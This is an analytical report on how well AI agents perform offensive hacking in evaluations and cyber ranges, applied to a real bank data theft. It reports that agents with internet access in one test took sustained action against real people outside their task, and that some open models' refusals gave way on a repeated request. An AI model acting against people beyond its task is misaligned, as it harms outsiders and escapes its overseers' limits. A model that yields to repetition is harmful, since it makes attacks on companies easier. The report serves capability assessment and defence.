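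The agent also missed a flaw that at least one professional found, an SQL injection flaw in a login page that exposed users' passwords. Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed. It found all four with the help of hints, but found the SQL injection flaw only with the most detailed one. They concluded that the agent mainly struggled to recognise promising weaknesses, and that it could usually exploit one once it knew where to look.

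We don't know how much the bank attacker contributed himself, and this makes that question more important. If his agent had the same difficulty, a knowledgeable user would have helped it a lot by pointing it at the right page. But ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and the RAND researchers needed no such knowledge with models released only months later.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which removed one of the main obstacles a real intruder faces. Their involvement was probably necessary, because an agent can damage a live system by accident. In one of AISI's own tests, reported in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of them around the start of October,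 as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Such risks are a good reason why researchers rarely test agents on live targets.

### How far the strongest models can get

Testers usually use cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack.

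AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a way through, so the models had to find their own.

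Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that public users face.

These results are remarkable, but we can learn little from them about the bank hacks. The attacker used cheaper models two months earlier. The Last Ones also starts with the intruder already inside the network, and most of its steps involve moving from one computer to another. The bank attacker mainly needed to get data out of a web service that anyone could reach, and he apparently never entered the core systems. A model that gets only a third of the way through The Last Ones could still be good enough to steal data from a neglected loan-enquiry page.

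### Cheap and open models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading American models. On 70 short tasks, which included attacks on websites, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. On these tasks, the open models were four to five months behind the best closed ones.

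RAND's agent used Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If AISI's tasks are a fair guide, a model that anyone could download in June 2026 could probably have solved many of the challenges that RAND's participants failed to solve. This inference combines two different sets of tests, but it connects the trial to the kind of model the bank attacker used much better than any result for Mythos or Astra does.

The open models did worse on longer attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then seven months old and had never been among the strongest models for hacking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack scenarios, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in.

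Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July, did better. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed it with AISI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed all of it in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

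A weaker model's lower price may partly make up for its lower ability. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are little use against a single target if the model gets stuck at the same point every time, but they are very useful to an attacker who doesn't care which company he robs and can try a different website after each failure.

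The safeguards did little to restrict these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but it complied when the testers repeated the request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks.

No public test seems to cover the exact models from the bank hacks. CrowdStrike identified the main one as DeepSeek v4.1-flash. It is slightly newer than the model AISI tested but belongs to a cheaper line, so it could score higher or lower. The attacker also had GLM-5.3, which is probably at least as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

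### Ability and practical effect

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an AI research group, shows that a big improvement in one hacking ability may have a much less certain effect in practice. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting one that is already known. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months).

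The evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected companies to help them secure their software. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

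The free program curl was a useful test because its maintainers had already checked the code thoroughly, including with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its skill at exploiting flaws was of little use because curl had hardly any left.

The South Korean banks are close to the opposite case, since regulators found many old faults there. A much weaker model than Mythos can do serious damage to such systems, and a stronger one might add very little. The best models' progress in exploitation is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helped this attacker. It mattered more whether a cheap model could notice an old mistake on an unfamiliar Korean website, which most benchmarks don't test.

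### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests have no defenders, so an agent can send hundreds of clumsy requests without being stopped. A real bank might block the agent's address or take the page offline. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people who can detect and counter an attack, and they note that AI may be strengthening defenders too. The lack of defenders in tests matters less for the bank hacks, because regulators found that round-the-clock monitoring was often missing.

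A bigger difference is that participants in a trial have permission, so they can't go to prison for succeeding, and Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000. Many people who could now break into a bank with an agent won't try, because it is a crime or because they don't want to hurt anyone. Tests can estimate how many people are capable of such an attack, but the number of attackers also depends on how many are willing. An agent might make more people willing by making the work look easy or feel less like hacking, but no trial has measured either effect.

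Testers also choose the target, which usually makes the task easier because a puzzle always has a solution and a real website may not. It can also make the task harder, because a criminal can skip any company that gives him trouble. A method that works on one website in fifty would look useless in most laboratory tests but could still produce a dozen thefts from a list of 600 companies.

Finally, a test ends when the agent reaches the hidden text or the last computer, but a thief still has to find a buyer, get paid and avoid arrest. The bank attacker apparently needed advice on finding a buyer. AI may have lowered the bar for stealing records much more than for profiting from them.

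### What the tests imply for the bank hacks

The experiments make it considerably more plausible that a person with little skill could have carried out these attacks, which is one part of the experts' claim. Before the RAND follow-up, it was reasonable to doubt that an agent could make any progress without an expert to guide it. By October 2026 the attacker had models probably about as good as those RAND used, and some of his targets were probably no harder than the challenges in RAND's tests.

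The controlled tests give more limited support to the claim that he would have failed without AI. Almost all of RAND's participants failed the harder attack chains when they had no AI, so a beginner would probably have struggled with any bank where he had to combine several steps. That result doesn't apply to the break-ins that used publicly known weaknesses, and no trial has compared an AI agent with the older free tools on those.

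If chatbots had already turned large numbers of novices into capable attackers by 2025, RAND's trial should have found a bigger effect on complete attacks. The agents that did so well in the tests arrived later, in the first half of 2026, shortly before 瀬治山's count of leaks through Japanese websites jumped in July. That timing is consistent with AI agents contributing to the jump, though other causes could explain it.

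The low cost is probably the most worrying sign of how many other people could do the same. An attacker no longer needs much money or a restricted model to attempt attacks that most of RAND's technical participants failed at a year earlier. Neither the trial nor the follow-up can show how many people have tried, and no test score could show whether the man behind the two servers was a beginner.
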